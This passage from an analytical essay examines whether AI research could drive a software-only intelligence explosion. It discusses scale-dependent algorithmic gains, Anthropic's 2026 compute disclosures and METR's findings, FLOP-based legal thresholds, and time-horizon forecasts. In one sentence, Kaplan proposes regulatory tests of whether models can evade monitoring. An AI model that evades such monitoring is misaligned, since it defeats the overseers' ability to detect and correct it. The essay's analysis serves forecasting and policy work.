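The case where compute stands still matters because of an argument about AI that does AI research. In a software-only intelligence explosion, better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI, and so on without more chips. Whether this feeds on itself depends on a number r:

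r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency and the loop speeds up, whereas below 1 the loop slows down. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Two essays in Epoch AI's newsletter argued that scale-dependent gains make an explosion less likely. One of them, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), separates past advances that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. It draws on experiments from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a preprint Josephson wrote with colleagues at the University of Chicago. In a GPT-2 variant with 165 million parameters, three scale-independent changes (layer normalization, rotary position encoding and a faster attention routine) together cut the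 compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The transformer, which Josephson classes as scale-dependent, cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to scale-dependent advances and concludes that a laboratory short of compute would struggle to find the next transformer.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* objected that the three largest advances on Josephson's list were all first developed at tiny scale. That seems right, and it weakens the conclusion, because Josephson's evidence shows at what scale these advances help but not at what scale people discover them. The experiments were run at a single small scale, so they couldn't show how any gain changes with compute.

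Ho's essay gives one reason to raise the estimate of r and one to lower it. Replacing the old threefold estimate of software progress with tenfold multiplies the numerator of r by log 10/log 3, or about 2.1. But some of that progress came from training ever larger models with the same few ideas, and that source would run out. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the second effect. By its reading of Gundlach's extrapolations, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of compute, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. This lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. If that held generally, it would nearly cancel Ho's upward correction. Ho ended up thinking an explosion less likely than before, but did not rule one out.

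*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) accepts the direction of this argument but disputes the size of the correction. Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and warns that he invented all the essay's figures for illustration. The argument for a large correction supposes that researchers discover mixtures of experts when the largest runs use 10²² FLOP, a scale at which the design saves a factor of only 1.1. Runs then grow to 10²⁵ FLOP, where it saves a factor of 4. Crediting the discovery with the full factor of 4 would count as algorithmic progress a gain that depended on a thousandfold increase in compute, which wouldn't happen in a software-only explosion.

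Davidson doubts that companies measure progress this way. Suppose a company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. It works out from the 2025 scaling curve that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

To remove the bias, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP, then work out how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5. The growth rate in r is the logarithm of this gain, so r falls by about a quarter (log 2.5 is 76% of log 3.3).

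A difference of a quarter could matter if r is close to 1, but the bias shrinks when the company compares its methods more often. In the example, tripling compute raises the new methods' advantage by a third. Suppose the scale dependence and the compute both arrive evenly over the year and the company compares its methods every three months. Each comparison then involves a quarter of the scale dependence and a quarter of the growth in compute, so its bias is a sixteenth of the annual bias. The four biases add up to a quarter of the annual one, which reduces the overstatement from 33% to about 7%. This is why Davidson expects the correction to be small, and the arithmetic is sound.

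Forethought's 13-month figure and Davidson's small correction are compatible because Forethought starts from a fixed LSTM baseline, while Davidson starts from last quarter's methods. Observational estimates that track the least compute needed to reach a fixed capability level also mostly avoid the bias, because the newer models in these comparisons use less compute than the older ones.

Nobody outside the companies knows how they calculate their gains, and Davidson asks them to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale. His argument also leaves open how strongly gains depend on scale, even for his own example, mixtures of experts. Forethought cites estimates that mixtures of experts cut compute by a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰, while the joint scaling law fitted by Ludziejewski's team implies a factor of about 3 at both.

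Compute can also affect which ideas researchers find, and adjusting the measured gain cannot capture this. Forethought describes algorithms as coming from pools that open up as compute grows. Larger experiments make scale-dependent gains more visible, so weaker researchers can spot them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would gradually exhaust the open pools. But an intelligence explosion that began at 10³² FLOP might start with pools that researchers working at 10²⁷ FLOP have not seen, and Forethought accepts that this could raise the estimate of progress as easily as lower it.

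### Compute as a predictor in 2026

McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is less than a fortieth of what the simple forecast implies for the strongest models. That forecast assumes that compute drives the frontier. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, and fivefold annual growth from there gives about 4 × 10²⁷ by November 2026. According to the Chinese site ITHome (IT之家), some of these Claude models advanced the frontier, and some used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish credits much of the recent gain to better algorithms.

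Anthropic didn't say which models it meant, and it said only "most", so its largest ones could be bigger. Outsiders can't check the figure, but it fits an earlier case. According to Ho, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth as much training compute. GPT-5 also used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had scaled up post-training instead, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

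If the index still has its old relationship to effective compute, a developer that gained 14 index points in a year without enlarging its training runs would need 50-fold software progress, which is the very top of Ho's 80% interval. So either Anthropic's software progress has been exceptionally fast or the slope of the line relating the index to effective compute has changed.

For its assessment of Anthropic, METR's staff spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its employees. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, November 2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that this was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". The economics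 writer Noah Smith quotes METR's guess that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion).

METR claims only that training compute can't explain why progress doubled in speed. Training compute may still have grown and contributed at its usual rate. The finding covers C in the Whitfill equations but not E, which critics have focused on. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and growing fourfold a year. Much of that spending goes to serving customers, but some pays for experiments. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a writer who works at OpenAI reports the objection that Anthropic's spending has grown even faster than its capabilities. The economists Luis Garicano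 and Alex Imas also find that rising inputs explain much of the acceleration and that each unit of progress costs more than the last.

Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish conceded that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details would give others a road map. The timing of the speed-up also depends on models the public can't use. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

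One reason for caution about the 80% is that, in the assessment, employees using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the index rose 1.9 times as fast. Either people misjudge their own speed-up or most of it is lost before it reaches a finished model, as would happen if a chip shortage delayed experiments. METR didn't find evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues sketch an extension that adds research labour L to experimental compute, with algorithms improving in proportion to (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ. If AI systems now count as labour, L can grow much faster than any company hires, and software progress no longer has to track compute. A forecast would then need a third input, for which no public series exists.

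Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues in the essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones, and a growing share of progress comes from better data and from techniques applied after pretraining. In her view, scaling laws predict pretraining loss, and people have wrongly assumed that they also predict usefulness.

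The events of 2026 support much of Hooker's argument. So does Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same training compute and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But the effective-compute formula also predicts that a small new model can beat a large old one when A grows, and the comparison doesn't show that a larger run with the new methods would gain nothing. Companies that can train frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP still spend more on compute every year, for experiments, reinforcement learning and answering users' queries. Hooker makes a stronger case against judging a model's capability by the size of its final training run than against compute as a cause of progress.

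### Legal thresholds

Legislators, however, chose to set thresholds by the size of the training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer knows how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. They work as long as models below the threshold don't have dangerous abilities.

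Software progress moves ability below it. If a given capability first needs 10²⁶ FLOP, the time until it needs only 10²⁵ depends on the rate at which the requirement falls:

| Estimate of progress | Time for the compute requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|
| Halving every 13 months (Forethought, constant 10¹⁸ FLOP) | 43 months |
| 3-fold a year (older pretraining estimate) | 25 months |
| 10-fold a year (Ho's best guess) | 12 months |
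| 16-fold to 60-fold a year (MIRI, catching up) | 7 to 10 months |

The last row comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach a level of ability already achieved. That rate is higher partly because a small model can gain some of a larger model's ability by training on its output, and the usual accounting leaves out the larger model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. A rule that counts only a model's own FLOP will therefore miss some models whose ability came from a run far above the threshold.

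McCandlish says the threshold has already failed, because 10²⁶ on its own left this year's hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic, which called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed SB 53, has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish adds that the lower threshold might catch more of Anthropic's models than its rivals', since the company believes it trains more efficiently. At Ho's rate, the tenfold cut would repair the rule for one year.

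Higher thresholds also separate models of similar ability. GPT-5, with about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, would sit almost exactly on California's line, while Grok 4 is at about five times that level. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan proposes that regulators combine capability benchmarks on finished models with tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the companies, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. Josephson argued in 2025 that a FLOP threshold is hard to define because some gains work at any scale, and that longer reasoning at the time of use makes it harder.

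Caps on training runs, as opposed to reporting thresholds, look somewhat better if gains depend on scale. One proposed treaty would limit runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, on the assumption that the compute needed for any ability falls threefold a year. Forethought points out that if most past gains required growing compute, a cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would weaken. Scale dependence would instead count against plans such as AI 2040, which would slow algorithmic progress but let runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035, because scale-dependent improvements would be hard to miss with that much compute. The Claude disclosures suggest that a cap on single runs would leave a lot of progress untouched. They don't refute the case for caps, though, because a company with Anthropic's budget may have found its efficient methods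 through large experiments that a real cap would have banned.

### Extending the trend in time horizons

Because the inputs are so hard to work with, some forecasters ignore them and extend the trend in capability instead. Pimpale and colleagues do this when they forecast from release dates, as do most people who use METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs models on the same tasks and fits a curve of each model's success rate against human time. A model's horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. From 2019 to 2025, the horizons of leading models doubled about every seven months, through several changes in how developers built and trained them. A forecaster who extends this trend doesn't need to know whether the next gain will come from compute, data or architecture.

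For the same reason, the trend line gives no warning when something changes. *METR Time Horizons* expected the fast pace of 2024 and 2025 to slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November 2026, when METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months and public models had reached time horizons of 27 hours. At that pace, horizons would reach a working month, about 167 hours, by the autumn of 2027, after 2.6 more doublings. In 2025, simple extrapolation put a one-month horizon in 2029, and the slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues put it in 2033.

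Single estimates are noisy. In April 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI reported METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the current rate. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks can be scored automatically, that they rarely penalize mistakes or involve other agents, and that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that 50% success is a low bar and that tools wrapped around the model, such as code interpreters, may account for much of the performance.

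Ramez Naam, a technology writer, uses data to make the objection in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models complete real in-house research tasks of different lengths. From these results, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He then forecasts this 80% horizon from benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that it doubles with every five points on the capability index. These forecasts are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Naam says the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of rapid self-improvement, overshoots by more than 100 times.

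Two differences may explain part of this gap. METR measures its tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer would take, while the companies' tasks come from specialists, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. If the whole factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink to a factor of 3 or 4. AI 2027 had also said that real work might lag well behind the benchmark.

A constant gap between the benchmark and real horizons, like a constant multiplier, also has a limited effect on dates. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each the real horizon would trail the benchmark by 18 months. Naam argues that the slopes differ, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. If so, as with a different exponent, the delay grows with every extrapolated year. But one company's figures over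 a few months are weak evidence for a slope, and OpenAI revised its method during that period.

Smith reports an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for distrusting a slow trend even when it is well measured. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because a persistent enough system can collect many overlooked results at once. Naam had argued in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Two months later, METR's assessment found faster progress than Naam's public data could show, but it relied on benchmark scores, which Naam disputes. The best available check on both is the monthly success rates that OpenAI now publishes. Anthropic has not released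 an equivalent series.
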